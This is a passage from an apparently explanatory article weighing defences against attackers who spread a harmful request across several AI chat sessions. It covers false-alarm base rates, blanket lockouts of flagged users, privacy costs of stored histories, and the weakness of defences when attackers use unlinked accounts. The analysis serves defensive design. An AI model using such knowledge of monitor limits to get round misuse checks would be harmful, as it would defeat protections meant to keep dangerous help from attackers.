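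Fewer than 1% of the flagged users are attackers. For half of them to be attackers, the detector could flag only about one honest user in 11,000. In a group where one person in 100 is an attacker, about 48% of the people flagged by the same detector would be attackers. This is a reason to use the most intrusive checks only for the most dangerous subjects, where attackers probably make up a larger share of the people asking.

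False alarms also accumulate. If a session-level detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations at random, someone who has 100 conversations a year has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the detector will instead repeatedly flag people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as security testers, chemists or, in the bakery example, apprentices.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. TurnGate withholds a reply, and an honest user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. In its tests, a block also ended the conversation, which is more inconvenient. Brown and colleagues' defence refuses all further requests from a flagged user. In the example, this would lock out 9,999 honest people to stop 90 attackers. A service could instead check flagged users more closely, or limit only the answers related to the suspected goal.

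Cross-session defences take some privacy from honest users even when they raise no false alarms. A session-level monitor reads a conversation that the service already has to process. Brown and colleagues' defence also needs a stable identity for each user and a lasting record of the messages that looked most suspicious. That record may well include the messages people would least like others to read, such as questions about drugs, illness or violence. Liao and colleagues' search needs an even larger record, because any old message might turn out to be relevant.

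A service can delete these records sooner, but if it deletes them after three days, it can't detect that a bakery visitor has returned after a week. It could also delete the text and keep only a risk score for each conversation. That would be less intrusive, but a user appealing against a false accusation couldn't show what the conversation had been about.

The bakery shouldn't need to identify its customers and store everything they ask just to protect a bread recipe. A session-level check of each reply would stop the simplest version of the visitor's plan without any new records. When the risk is help with a biological weapon, the possible harm could justify keeping histories for longer and checking identities, if the service can connect the accounts an attacker uses. If attackers can still use accounts it can't connect, most of the histories it stores will belong to honest users, and the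 service will gain little protection.
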